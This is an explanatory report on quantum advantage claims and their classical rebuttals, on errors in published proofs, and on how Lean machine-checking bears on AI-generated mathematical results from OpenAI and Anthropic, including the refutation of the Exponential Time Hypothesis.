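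The experiment starts with a circuit of Clifford gates, which an ordinary computer can simulate quickly for any number of qubits. Because the circuit is easy to simulate, the experimenters can measure its fidelity, or how close the machine came to the intended state. Extra qubits check for errors, and the experimenters keep only the runs in which no check finds one, about one in 2,600 for the 64-qubit circuit. They then insert T gates, which make the circuit hard to simulate once there are enough of them. They place these gates only where the checks can't detect them, so the same faults still trigger the same checks. The fidelity measured on the easy circuit, minus a small correction, is therefore a guaranteed minimum for the hard one.

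The first version had 70 qubits in a line, 70 layers of two-qubit gates and 468 T gates. IBM declared the field "firmly in the quantum advantage era". The paper was more careful, and its later version said that better methods and hardware would probably change the time needed to simulate this circuit.

Within about three weeks, Manabe, Gu and Pan (2026) had done so in *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment*. Feng Pan had also helped to beat Sycamore. The team started at one end of the line of qubits and worked along it, absorbing one qubit's entire history at a time, instead of following all the qubits forward in time. Each qubit meets its neighbour at 35 gates, and each of these gates leaves a link with two possible values, so the largest table has 2^35 entries, compared with 2^70 for a full quantum state. IBM's own search for a good order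 of calculation had produced a table 256 times larger. T gates do not change the links, so their number did not affect the table's size.

On 256 GPUs, the calculation took 37 minutes and gave the exact probabilities of all 2,051 strings that IBM had published. IBM's machine had taken 16 minutes. But imitating noisy samples takes less computation than checking them. At the guaranteed fidelity of 28.4%, 583 exact samples mixed with 1,468 random strings would be as good as IBM's 2,051, and the team estimated that generating the 583 would take under 11 minutes. The exact probabilities also gave a fidelity of about 35%, consistent with IBM's guarantee.

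IBM's team then joined the two ends of the line into a ring, which removes the place where the sweep begins. The new circuit had 64 qubits, 73 layers and 314 T gates, with a guaranteed fidelity of at least 34.9%. Manabe, Gu and Pan judged it out of reach of their method, and they are authors on the revised IBM paper.

In November, *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments* (Qiu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) reported sampling this circuit and an earlier one without T gates, each on eight GPUs. The earlier circuit also had 70 qubits, and its hardness came from the way the experimenters measured the output. Its entanglement is so strong that half of the output bits are uniformly random. The program picks 35 bits at random and works out the other 35 from a table of 2^35 numbers, which fits in the memory of two GPUs. It took 21 minutes, whereas the experimenters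 had estimated that classical simulation would take up to 10^25 seconds, or about 3 × 10^17 years.

The ring circuit had a different weakness, caused by its checks. Good checks detect almost everything early in a circuit, which leaves room for undetected T gates only near the end. One of the 314 T gates was in the first 50 layers, and 278 were in the last ten. A late T gate can affect only a few output bits and adds little to the largest table. Qiu and colleagues' program picks the first 44 bits at random, which is nearly right for such a well-mixed state. It then computes the exact probabilities of all 2^20 (about a million) possible endings and samples one.

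| Circuit | Quantum computer | Classical computers |
|---|---|---|
| 70 qubits in a line, no T gates | 1,726 samples in 1,950 s, fidelity 0.37 | 1,726 ideal samples in 1,265 s on 8 GPUs |
| 70 qubits in a line, 468 T gates | 2,051 samples in 966 s, fidelity at least 0.284 | Exact probabilities of all samples in 2,236 s on 256 GPUs |
| 64 qubits in a ring, 314 T gates | 1,389 samples in 870 s, fidelity at least 0.349 | 1,389 samples in 864 s on 8 GPUs, fidelity at least 0.908 |
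| 64 qubits, 35 T gates in the first half | Fidelity at least 0.162 | Beyond these methods |

The last row shows the circuit the experimenters posted in response, within a week. It has more T gates early on, but only seven check qubits instead of twelve, and its guaranteed fidelity is less than half the previous circuit's. The best order Qiu and colleagues could find for it needs tables of 2^61 entries, while their program can handle about 2^40. They do not think checkable circuits must always be easy to simulate, and they give counterexamples to the simplest versions of that idea.

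Whether a claim survives also depends on the number of qubits. The coin-tossing method for circuits without T gates needs a 256 GiB table at 70 qubits, 8 TiB at 80 and 256 TiB at 90. Qiu and colleagues estimate that it becomes impractical for GPU clusters somewhere between 80 and 90 qubits. A claim that failed at 70 qubits could therefore survive this method at 90, if the machine's fidelity stayed high enough.

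IBM's other two claims concern averages instead of samples. The company Qedma, with the Japanese research institute RIKEN and the company BlueQubit, reported quantum behaviour that the leading classical simulations could not reproduce. In *Observable Estimation in the Absence of Classical Verification* (2026), the company Algorithmiq tried to earn trust by validating each step of the computation instead of its final answer. By early December 2026, no classical reply to either claim had become prominent. Four months without one is weak evidence that the claims will hold. Replies to IBM's 2023 experiment and the first Chicago circuit came quickly once the right group took an interest, but the reply to the 2019 circuit took two years.

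### A public scoreboard

The Chicago exchange went so quickly partly because both sides used the Quantum Advantage Tracker, a website where researchers post circuits, results and running times for others to beat. IBM set it up with Algorithmiq, BlueQubit and the Flatiron Institute, a research centre in New York. It has separate sections for averages with error bars, optimisation problems where any answer gives a bound, and problems whose answers a classical computer can check. Independent reviewers assess each entry, and the submission instructions, *Submit your quantum advantage candidate*, include labelling the problem as baseline, active or superseded.

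One problem with a checkable answer is finding the hidden string in a "peaked" circuit, which looks random but returns that string far more often than any other. For a 49-qubit example, Quantum Advantage Tracker's *Advantage trackers* page listed an IBM run that took 633 seconds on the quantum processor and 197 on a classical one, and a BlueQubit tensor-network run that took 2,400 seconds on one GPU. Both found the string. IBM's *Quantum Advantage Tracker*, an article about the site, reports more than 30 submissions and that the lead sometimes switches between quantum and classical computers as methods improve.

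In another 2026 experiment, researchers used 120 qubits of an IBM processor to simulate electrons hopping along a chain of 60 sites, a standard problem called the Fermi–Hubbard model, and measured 7,260 quantities in 166 seconds. They first estimated a speedup of about 3,000 times over classical methods, then revised it to 500. Another group's GPU program reduced it to 36. In August, Ouyang, Chi and Chan (*Fast classical simulation of 'Fast, accurate, high-resolution simulation...'*, 2026) matched the experiment's accuracy in less time than the quantum processor took, using at most 120 GPUs and about 30 dollars of cloud computing.

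The claimants' classical program follows the quantum state forward in time. Entanglement along the chain keeps growing, so the program's tables needed a width of 4,096. Ouyang and colleagues worked along the chain instead, as Manabe and colleagues did, and needed a width of only 32. The quantum experiment was accurate to about 1%, and the comparison ignored the classical processing around it. The experiment itself was sound, but the claimants had compared it with a simulation method poorly suited to the problem.

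### Has advantage been achieved?

When Hangleiter asked colleagues in quantum computing whether anyone had achieved quantum advantage, fewer than half thought so. Many had dismissed the idea after Sycamore fell. Hangleiter thinks they are mistaken, and bases the case on the random circuit experiments that came later:

| Experiment | Qubits | Cycles | Simulated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2019 | 53 | 20 | Yes |
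| USTC, 2021 | 56 | 20 | Within reach |
| Google, 2024 | 70 | up to 32 | No |
| Quantinuum, 2025 | 56 | 20 | No |
| USTC, 2025 | 83 | 32 | No |
| Quantinuum, 2026 | 98 | 26 | No |

Simulators have improved a great deal since 2019 by finding better orders of contraction and exploiting low fidelity. No one has found a method that avoids the exponential growth of the largest table, and low fidelity helps less as machines improve. Google's and USTC's scores are around 0.1%, so a simulation needs only about a thousandth of the computation of an exact one. Quantinuum's machine, which uses individual charged atoms as qubits, scores around 10%, so a simulation needs about a tenth. Google first reported its larger circuits in 2023, and they have already gone longer without being classically simulated than Sycamore's did.

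Sceptics object that nobody has directly checked the circuits that classical computers have yet to match. The scores reported for these circuits are extrapolated from easier ones, and Hangleiter himself calls them "a proxy of a proxy" for the fidelity. IBM made the same complaint when it announced its own alternative. The score can also mislead, because some classical programs score well with a fidelity close to zero by cutting a circuit into small pieces that they can simulate quickly. These programs' scores fall by a factor of about e^0.4 to e^0.5 per cycle, compared with e^0.2 to e^0.4 for the experiments. Over 32 cycles, an exponent of 0.4 leaves a score of about 0.0003%, and an exponent of 0.2 leaves about 0.2%. The experiments are ahead for now, but a modest improvement in these programs could close the gap in score for the noisier machines.

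Hangleiter responds by defining the task by fidelity instead of score, but the first version of this definition, from January 2026, had a flaw. It asked only for samples that match some quantum state close enough to the ideal one. There is always a state with a fidelity of about 79% that gives perfectly random strings when measured in the usual way, so tossing coins would have satisfied the definition. Hangleiter learned of this flaw from AI tools during revision. The December version requires the machine to produce one state before anyone decides how to measure it. Most of the experiments measured their states in only one way, so readers must assume that the other measurements would have worked equally well. Physicists would normally accept that assumption, but cryptographers would not. Hangleiter compares this to the first tests of Bell's inequality in the 1980s, which persuaded most physicists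 that nature breaks the rules of classical physics, although some loopholes took decades to close.

There is some reason to trust the fidelities reported for quantum machines. Whenever someone has later computed the exact probabilities for a circuit experiment, as with Sycamore and all three simulated Chicago circuits, the resulting fidelity has agreed with the experimenters' estimate or exceeded their guaranteed minimum. Estimates of classical running time have a much worse record, because they describe only the methods the experimenters tried. A forecaster can reasonably accept an announced fidelity and treat an announced "million years" as the time taken by one known program. The sceptics' strongest evidence is therefore the list of failed running-time estimates, though it is weaker for random circuits with 70 or more qubits, which the leading simulation groups have had years to attack.

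Random circuit sampling also has a scaling problem. If the error rate per gate stays constant as circuits grow, a classical algorithm can simulate the noisy output in polynomial time, at least for circuits of moderate depth, and the exponential speedup disappears. Hangleiter replies that engineers have so far reduced errors faster than they have added qubits, and that error correction, which encodes each qubit in many physical ones, can continue the trend. Machines with about 100 corrected qubits would test whether it can. Hangleiter expects them to need 1,000 to 10,000 physical qubits and proposes repeating the sampling experiment on them as the next milestone.

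## Errors in proofs, and what machine checking changes

In the hardware contests, the experiments were usually sound but the running-time estimates failed. An algorithm that exists only on paper can fail because its proof contains a mistake. For most of the subject's history, the only way to find such a mistake was for another expert to read the proof, which could take anywhere from a week to more than a year. Computers can now check some proofs line by line. This catches mistakes in the reasoning, but a person still has to check that the proved statement is the one the author claimed.

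### Chen's quantum algorithm for lattice problems

On 10 April 2024 Yilei Chen, a cryptographer at Tsinghua University who had helped develop the quantum algorithm for short integer solutions, posted a much larger claim about lattices. A lattice is the grid of points formed by adding whole-number multiples of a set of basis vectors, and the basic problem is to find its shortest non-zero vector. This can be hard when the basis vectors are long. For example, (7, 10) and (5, 7) are both longer than 8, but ten times the second minus seven times the first is (1, 0). In hundreds of dimensions nobody knows how to find such combinations efficiently, and the best polynomial-time methods can miss the shortest length by a factor that grows almost exponentially with the dimension n. *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* (Chen, 2024) claimed that a quantum computer could estimate that length to within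 a factor of about n^4.5 in polynomial time.

The algorithm attacked a related problem called learning with errors, in which someone has a secret list of numbers and publishes many weighted sums of them, each with a small error. If the secret is (2, 3), the weights are (5, 8) and the arithmetic is modulo 17, the exact sum is 10 + 24 = 34, which is 0, and the published number might be 1. Gaussian elimination would recover the secret from a few exact sums, but it magnifies the errors until they hide the answer. Oded Regev had already shown that a fast quantum algorithm for this problem would give one for approximating the shortest vector in every lattice.

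Kyber, the encryption scheme that NIST selected alongside Dilithium, relies on a version of learning with errors. Chen said that the algorithm did not break Kyber. With errors of constant size, the algorithm needs a modulus of at least about n², or roughly 590,000 for Kyber at n = 768, while Kyber's modulus is 3,329. Still, Aaronson (2024), in *That IACR preprint*, thought that the result, if correct, would leave lattice cryptography one polynomial improvement away from a break, with few good candidates to replace it. One reader of the post worked out that the algorithm would already have broken a well-known protocol by Urmila Mahadev that lets an ordinary computer verify a quantum computer's answers, because that protocol uses an enormous modulus.

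The algorithm had nine steps and used tools new to the field, and after a week Aaronson reported that none of the specialists was ready to give a verdict. Omri Shmueli posted a preprint claiming a bug, which Chen said was not a problem. Then, on 18 April, Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found a real bug in Step 9, where the algorithm turns a quantum state into a linear equation about the secret. Chen had written the state as though its amplitudes repeated with a certain period, which would have let the algorithm extend the pattern to a larger range of values. The amplitudes did not repeat, so the formula for the extended state included too few vectors.

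Chen added a note to the paper the same day, saying that Step 9 "contains a bug, which I don't know how to fix" (quoted in Schneier 2024, *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique*). Without that step the algorithm yields no equations, so no weaker result survived either. A later proposal to replace the step depends on an extra assumption about the parameters.

Before the bug became public, Schneier, a security researcher, advised being suspicious of any quantum algorithm that nobody can run. That is reasonable, though a small test was possible here. Chen's paper included a two-dimensional example, with code, of the quantum states after Steps 1 to 8, but the error was in Step 9.

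Something similar had happened in 2016, when Lior Eldar and Peter Shor announced an efficient quantum algorithm for a variant of another lattice problem. According to a reader of Aaronson's post, it looked plausible for about a day before Regev found the mistake. An author's reputation is therefore good evidence that a claim deserves attention, but weaker evidence that a new and complicated proof is right.

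### Babai's graph isomorphism algorithm

László Babai's claim stood for much longer before anyone found a mistake in it, and he repaired it. Two networks are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one produces the other. Trying every relabelling is impractical, since 20 points already allow 2.4 × 10^18 of them. Since the early 1980s, the best general bound for networks of n points had been about 2^√(n log n) steps. In November 2015 Babai announced an algorithm that takes 2^((log n)^c) steps for some constant c. This running time, called quasipolynomial, grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than the old bound.

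The paper was long and difficult, and a leading conference accepted it in 2016. Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow used it as an example of a proof too daunting to master in *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Fortnow starts by assuming that any new proof is wrong, but he admits that he has given up on fully understanding some famous ones and trusts the authors and whoever else has read them.

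Harald Helfgott, a number theorist, agreed to explain the whole of Babai's algorithm in a seminar in Paris. While preparing, he found an error in the running-time analysis of one recursive routine. On 4 January 2017 Babai replaced his quasipolynomial bound with a weaker one, still far better than the old bound. Five days later he announced that he had replaced the faulty recursive call and restored the original claim. Helfgott confirmed the repair and showed that the exponent c in the quasipolynomial bound can be 3.

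Babai's algorithm had given correct answers all along. The error cast doubt only on how fast its running time grows, but the speedup claim was entirely about that growth rate. The error went unnoticed for about fourteen months, compared with eight days for Chen's, even though conference reviewers had accepted Babai's paper.

Babai's result is correct but has no known practical use. Ignoring constants, 2^((log n)^3) drops below 2^√(n log n) only once n exceeds about 5.7 million, where both are around 2^11,300. Existing programs handle most real networks quickly by other means.

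### The attack on HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme whose security also depends on lattices. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review, though nobody had deployed it. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published by Anthropic on 28 July 2026, reports that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model worked with one researcher to find an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. Willison (2026) noted that the prompts reminded the model that the researchers wanted "genuinely hard findings", not easy ones.

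Cryptographers measure key strength in bits, where b bits means that the best known attack takes about 2^b steps. For a scheme with 128 bits, a computer doing 10^18 steps a second would need about 10^13 years. An attack that halved the number of bits would take the same computer 18 seconds. This is a quadratic speedup and the attack still takes exponential time, but it would break the scheme because it runs on ordinary hardware and avoids the slowdown that makes quadratic quantum speedups impractical.

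Ivezic reported that HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day. They knew the scheme best and had the strongest motive to find a flaw in the attack, so their withdrawal is better confirmation than most journal reviews. It came quickly because the attack was easier to check than Chen's or Babai's results. Anyone can run a classical attack on reduced keys and see whether it performs as the analysis predicts.

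The assumption that nobody would find a better classical method failed for HAWK, as it did for Max-E3LIN2 and short integer solutions, but in HAWK's case a machine did most of the searching.

### Claims from outside the field

Chen, Babai and Anthropic's researcher all got experts' attention within days, but most people who claim breakthroughs on famous problems never do. The computer scientist Gerhard Woeginger kept a public list of claimed resolutions of P versus NP that reached 116 entries for the years 1986 to 2016. Of these, 61 claimed that P equals NP, 49 that it does not, and six something else, such as that the question is undecidable.

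The 61 claimed proofs of P = NP are the relevant ones, since such a proof would usually provide a polynomial-time algorithm for thousands of problems that seem to need exponential time. None has held up. The list also omits most attempted proofs. In his post on Chen's paper, Aaronson mentioned that P = NP proofs "fill my inbox every day", and said Chen's paper was very different from them.

The record of zero out of 61 is very clear, but it applies to people without a track record in the field who claim to have settled its hardest question. It should count against an anonymous account that announces a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT, but not against someone like Chen.

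### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language in which people, or AI systems, write mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. For example, to state the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even, the author defines "even" and then writes that if a = 2k and b = 2m for some whole numbers k and m, then a + b = 2j for some whole number j. To prove it, the author supplies j = k + m and the rule of arithmetic that turns 2k + 2m into 2(k + m). A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from a definition, an axiom or a theorem it has already accepted. The kernel would reject the proof if the author supplied j = k + m + 1 instead.

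Lean's kernel checks a proof the same way whoever or whatever wrote it. A model can generate thousands of bad attempts, and one that passes is as good as if a careful mathematician had written it, which is why Lean suits AI so well. The kernel would have rejected errors like Chen's, a formula that leaves out some of the vectors in a state, or a mistake in a recursive running-time bound like Babai's.

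An author can leave a gap by writing "sorry" in place of a proof, and Lean will accept the gap with a warning. A reader therefore checks that no "sorry" remains and that the proof adds no unusual axioms. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI's August 2026 release, ten solutions to longstanding problems by a version of its Astra model, contained no "sorry". Anyone can repeat the check, using an independent kernel if they distrust the standard one.

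The remaining risk is that the theorem the kernel verifies may differ from the one in the press release. For example, the subset-sum problem asks whether some of a list of whole numbers add up to a given target. A textbook method fills in a table with one column for every total up to the target. Its running time is polynomial in the value of the target, and someone could state and prove that correctly in Lean. But a 30-digit target is about 10^30, so the table would have about 10^30 columns. Input size is usually measured by the number of digits, and by that measure the method takes exponential time. The Lean theorem would be correct, but someone could easily advertise this decades-old result as a proof that P = NP.

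Reading statements is far less work than reading proofs. For the August release, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that OpenAI listed the exact name, file and axioms of twelve main results. Someone checking the translation into Lean has twelve statements to read, rather than 249 pages of manuscript. At that stage the file listed the review status as "agent-reviewed", meaning that AI systems had done the reviewing.

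Writing such proofs now takes far less time and money. Cook, in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, recalls a 2005 estimate that formalizing one page of an undergraduate textbook took a 40-hour week. Assuming that research is 20 times harder, Cook estimated that formalizing the 166-page Navier–Stokes paper OpenAI released in September 2026 would take a person 132,800 hours. OpenAI's system took 17 hours. One of Cook's readers thought that comparing human working hours with elapsed computer time flattered the system. The reader estimated that the run used one or two million dollars of computing, enough to pay a mathematician for about 10,000 hours, which would make the saving in money closer to a factor of ten. Another reader observed that when proofs are cheap, the expensive human work is in the statement, where someone has to ask "did I write down the right thing?"

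### Why running times are hard to formalize

Theorems in pure mathematics often have short statements and use standard definitions. Speedup claims are harder to state in Lean because they are about running time, and defining running time requires a precise model of a computer.

Fortnow's *Complexity and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of Clemens Lautemann's theorem, which concerns problems that a randomized algorithm can solve quickly with only a tiny chance of error. The theorem shows that the answer to such a problem is yes exactly when there are strings z₁, z₂ and so on such that, for every string y, the algorithm accepts with at least one of z₁ ⊕ y, z₂ ⊕ y and so on as its random bits. (The symbol ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and writes 1 where they differ.) The clever part of the proof is a probability argument, which Claude could formalize without much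 trouble. But Lean also required details that people skip. The argument needs n^k to be smaller than 2^n, where n is the input length and n^k the number of random bits. With k = 3 that fails for inputs of two to nine bits, so they need separate treatment.

The main difficulty was proving that a computer can evaluate the whole expression in polynomial time, which the theorem also requires. This is so obvious that Fortnow had left it out of an earlier write-up. The expression consists only of ⊕, "or" and repeated use of a fast algorithm, so no reader would ask for a proof. Lean requires one in terms of a Turing machine, the simple abstract computer that complexity theorists use to define polynomial time, and writing that out is very laborious.

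Alan Cobham defined polynomial time without reference to machines, by building all the polynomial-time functions from a few basic ones with a restricted form of recursion. Fortnow worked out how to define just ⊕ this way. The recursion strips bits from one string at a time, but ⊕ has to read two strings together. The solution uses four helper functions and a counter string, which is 122 bits long for two 10-bit inputs. Fortnow invited readers to imagine doing the same for a deep theorem.

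An author who wants a certificate quickly is tempted to formalize an algorithm's mathematical core and leave the running time in prose. The certificate would then be valid but would not cover the speedup. Readers of a machine-checked result should look at whether the formal statement includes the running time and, if so, how it defines a step.

The barrier to formalizing proofs is already lower than it was. Fortnow's example came from OpenAI's October release, which included a proof that randomness doesn't help algorithms with very little memory (L = RL = BPL) but no Lean version. OpenAI added one before Fortnow's post went up, and he suggested that readers might ignore the whole post. Matrix multiplication was probably easier to formalize from the start, because its running time can be defined by counting arithmetic operations, without modeling a machine.

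### OpenAI's October 2026 release

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, all from an internal model. The next morning Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that if the proofs held up, theoretical computer science had advanced more in a day than in the previous three decades. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI said that a result took on average roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, and promised more Lean versions as they became available.

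Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, took stock four days later:

| | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Problems given to the model | about 4,000 | |
| Problems with a published result | 372 | 9% of those given |
| Full solutions, by OpenAI's count | about 234 | 6% of those given |
| Solutions of special cases | about 100 | 3% of those given |
| Results with a complete Lean certificate | about 156 | 42% of the 372 |
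| Proofs withdrawn | 3 | 0.4% of the 722 manuscripts |
| Proofs repaired | 14 | 2% of the 722 manuscripts |

The three withdrawals came within a day of the release. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a single sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. Such dependencies could matter more as these collections grow. Leech and colleagues note that the release's 62-page solution of Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions (whether an algorithm can tell if an equation has a solution in fractions) depends on two other new results from the same release, neither of which anyone had confirmed when they wrote.

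An error rate of 0.4%, or 2.4% counting the repairs, would be excellent for research mathematics, where early versions often need fixing. But four days is very little time to read 722 manuscripts, and Babai's error took fourteen months to surface, so the true rate is almost certainly higher. The 156 results with certificates should have almost no errors, so errors in reasoning will be among the other 216 or so. OpenAI warned in the repository that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in Fortnow 2026, *OpenAI Math Collection*).

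The best earlier evidence on unformalized AI proofs is a small sample. In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on the ten research problems of the First Proof challenge. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) stressed how hard it is to establish correctness without expert review. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reported that at least five of the ten attempts were probably correct, but that experts had judged one incorrect that OpenAI had been confident about. The October model was far stronger, and OpenAI published only the results it believed, so applying February's failure rate to those results would be too pessimistic. The February attempts still show that a company's confidence in a written proof is weaker evidence of correctness than a machine-checkable certificate.

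Leech and colleagues also observed that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. This matters more for some results than for others. The most celebrated result proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how evenly the prime numbers are spread, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Its formal statement is nine lines long and takes its definition of the function from Mathlib, the public library of formal mathematics that most Lean projects share. A mathematician can check that in a few minutes and is unlikely to miss a discrepancy. A theorem about a complexity class takes much longer to check because it has its own definitions of machine, memory and error.

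### The denominator, and what was already known

When OpenAI released its ten solutions in August, it put the cost at under $2,000 each. Willison noted that there was no word on how many problems had used up $2,000 without being solved. Ten solutions from ten attempts would indicate a very different system from ten in a thousand. In October OpenAI disclosed the number of attempts. It had given the model about 4,000 problems and got a result for 9% of them, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Leech and colleagues compare this with a 45% success rate in an earlier OpenAI announcement.

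The 9% is how often the model solves a hard open problem. The chance that an announced solution is right is much higher, but it depends partly on that rate. If the model fails on about 3,650 problems, and whatever process OpenAI uses to select results wrongly passes 1% of those failures, about 36 of the 372 results would be false, or one in ten. All of them would be among the results without certificates, where they would make up about one in six. These numbers are only an illustration, and OpenAI's filter may be much better. But when a system attempts thousands of problems and fails at most of them, even a good filter leaves a noticeable share of errors among the results it passes. This concern doesn't apply in the same way to a person who submits a single proof after years of work. Results with a complete certificate avoid the problem because the Lean kernel is the filter.

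A certificate cannot establish that a result is new. In October 2025 OpenAI researchers announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the model had located them in published papers. The Decoder reported that the researchers admitted the mistake and deleted most of their posts. After the August 2026 release, experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without proper citation, although OpenAI had said there had been no progress on the problems for at least a decade. The August proofs were complete and correct, but the estimate of how far the model had moved beyond human work had to be revised. For October's 372 problems, that kind of correction takes longer than finding a sign error because it needs someone who happens to know the relevant paper. The classical answer to the modulo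 3 problem went unnoticed in the literature for well over a decade.

Some of the October results are faster algorithms. Fortnow's catalogue lists a polynomial-time method for scheduling on three identical machines and one that solves subset sum in about 2^(0.49n) steps, where n is the number of items. The standard method for subset sum, which dates from 1974, takes about 2^(0.5n) steps. The improvement is notable in theory, but at n = 100 it saves only a factor of two, before accounting for constant factors. Three weeks later OpenAI's model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, again with a Lean proof, but with far worse constant factors.

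## A correct speedup with no practical reach: the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis gives an exponential speedup for 3-SAT, the logic problem that complexity theorists treat as the standard example of a hard one. The speedup is correct, and no older method's running time grows as slowly. But on any input small enough for a computer to hold, the algorithm does an exhaustive search.

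### 3-SAT and the hypothesis

A 3-SAT puzzle has n on/off switches, called variables, and a list of rules, called clauses. Each clause names up to three variables and requires at least one of them to have a particular setting. An example with three variables is:

(x or y or z) and (not x or not y or z) and (x or not y or not z).

The first clause rules out all three variables being off. The second rules out x and y on with z off, and the third rules out y and z on with x off. The other five of the eight assignments are solutions. With more variables, a three-variable clause still rules out an eighth of all assignments. But the ruled-out sets overlap in complicated ways, and nobody knows a quick way to tell whether any assignment is left.

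Trying every assignment to a 3-SAT formula with n variables takes 2^n steps. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, notes that an algorithm Burkhard Monien and Ewald Speckenmeyer published in 1985 takes about 1.618^n. Gaspers (2019), in *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, lists later records of 1.328^n and, for randomized algorithms, 1.307^n. At n = 100, exhaustive search takes about 10^30 steps, and these three algorithms take about 8 × 10^20, 2 × 10^12 and 4 × 10^11. All of these running times are still exponential in n.

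In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that this would always be so. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) says that there is a constant c above zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the worst inputs. Since 1.307^n equals 2^(0.386n), c could be at most 0.386. Refuting the hypothesis requires showing that, for every c above zero, some algorithm solves 3-SAT in fewer than 2^(cn) steps, so an algorithm that only lowers the 0.386 limit would not be enough.

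### Why so many results depended on it

Researchers can rarely prove that a problem needs exponential time, but they can often show that a fast method for it would also solve 3-SAT fast. Gaspers gives the example of Vertex Cover, the problem of finding k points in a network such that every link touches at least one of them. A standard translation turns a formula with n variables and m clauses into a network with 2n + 3m points, so 100 variables and 400 clauses become 1,400 points. A subexponential method for Vertex Cover would therefore solve 3-SAT in subexponential time too.

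When a formula has far more clauses than variables, the translation produces a network too large for the argument to work. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Francis Zane solved this with the sparsification lemma. For any ε > 0, it replaces a formula with at most 2^(εn) formulas, each with a number of clauses proportional to n. So if ETH holds, Vertex Cover needs exponential time.

The same kind of argument gave limits for many other problems. For example, the obvious way to find k people who all know each other among n people is to check every group of k, which takes about n^k steps. ETH implied that no algorithm could do much better as k grows. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) estimate in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that "hundreds if not thousands" of lower bounds rested on ETH.

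### October 2026

OpenAI's announcement came on 26 October. The algorithm solves 3-SAT, and versions with any fixed clause length, in a number of steps that grows as

2^(O(n log log n / √(log n)))

times a polynomial, where O hides a constant factor. It also counts the solutions, which is a harder task than deciding whether one exists. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the accompanying Lean proof gives a slightly weaker bound. That bound is still subexponential, and Stefan Szeider of TU Wien, who read the formal statement, found that it says what OpenAI meant it to say.

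Anthropic published a separate proof within a day. According to the provenance note in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Anthropic's result also has a Lean proof. By 28 October, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof that is easier to read but gives a somewhat slower algorithm. Kintali's version shows only that for every ε > 0 there is an algorithm that takes about 2^(εn) steps, which is enough to refute the hypothesis. OpenAI also arranged for Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams to study the proof. Impagliazzo and Paturi had proposed the hypothesis.

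Unlike Babai's result, this one had two independent proofs, both formalized, and specialists had rewritten the argument twice within two days.

### How the algorithm works

Majdoddin explains Anthropic's version as a way of counting solutions without listing them. For example, the clauses (v or w or y) and (not y or x or z) share only the variable y. The five variables have 32 possible assignments. If y is true, the first clause holds for all four settings of v and w, and the second holds for three of the four settings of x and z, which gives 12 solutions. If y is false, the first clause holds for three settings and the second for all four, which gives 12 more. The total is 24, and y is the only variable whose settings had to be tried across both clauses.

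The algorithm does this with K large groups of clauses. Each group has a table that lists the settings of its variables that satisfy its clauses, and groups that share a variable must agree on its value. The tables form a tensor network like the ones that overtook Sycamore, and contracting it gives the number of solutions. In the hard case, every group shares variables with every other, and the computation takes about 2^(eS) steps, where S is the number of shared bits and e is the exponent per bit. Trying all settings gives e = 1. Multiplying the tables in the best order lowers e to about 4/9 for large K, but e is still a constant, so the running time is still exponential.

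Anthropic's algorithm can make e as small as one likes. It arranges the groups in a square grid and rewrites the requirement that the groups agree as an exact sum of terms, some added and some subtracted. The computer can calculate each term quickly if it first merges either the rows or the columns of the grid. This leaves a smaller problem of the same kind, and the algorithm repeats the step on it.

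Each extra level of repetition squares K, the number of groups the method can handle, and multiplies e by 1/√2 (about 0.71). After t levels, log K is 2^t times larger and e is 2^(t/2) times smaller, so e falls as 1/√(log K). K can be at most a small fixed power of the number of clauses. This limit produces the square root in the running time and makes the algorithm impractical, because halving e takes two more levels, which raises K to the fourth power. Cutting e by a factor of 1,000 takes 20 levels and makes the number of digits in K about a million times larger.

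According to Dias and Lima, OpenAI's proof has two routes. One copies variables until none occurs more than three times, then multiplies polynomials that represent the clauses. The other contracts a tensor network and gives the stronger bound.

### Where the crossover lies

Setting the hidden constant in OpenAI's bound to 1 gives a first estimate of the crossover size. With base-2 logarithms and L = log n, the bound drops below 2^n for good once log L is smaller than √L. They are equal at L = 16, so the crossover is at n = 2^16, or 65,536 variables. Industrial puzzles are often larger than that, but at this size both methods need 2^65,536 steps. To beat the older 1.307^n, log L / √L has to fall below 0.386, which happens near L = 558, or about 2^558 ≈ 10^168 variables.

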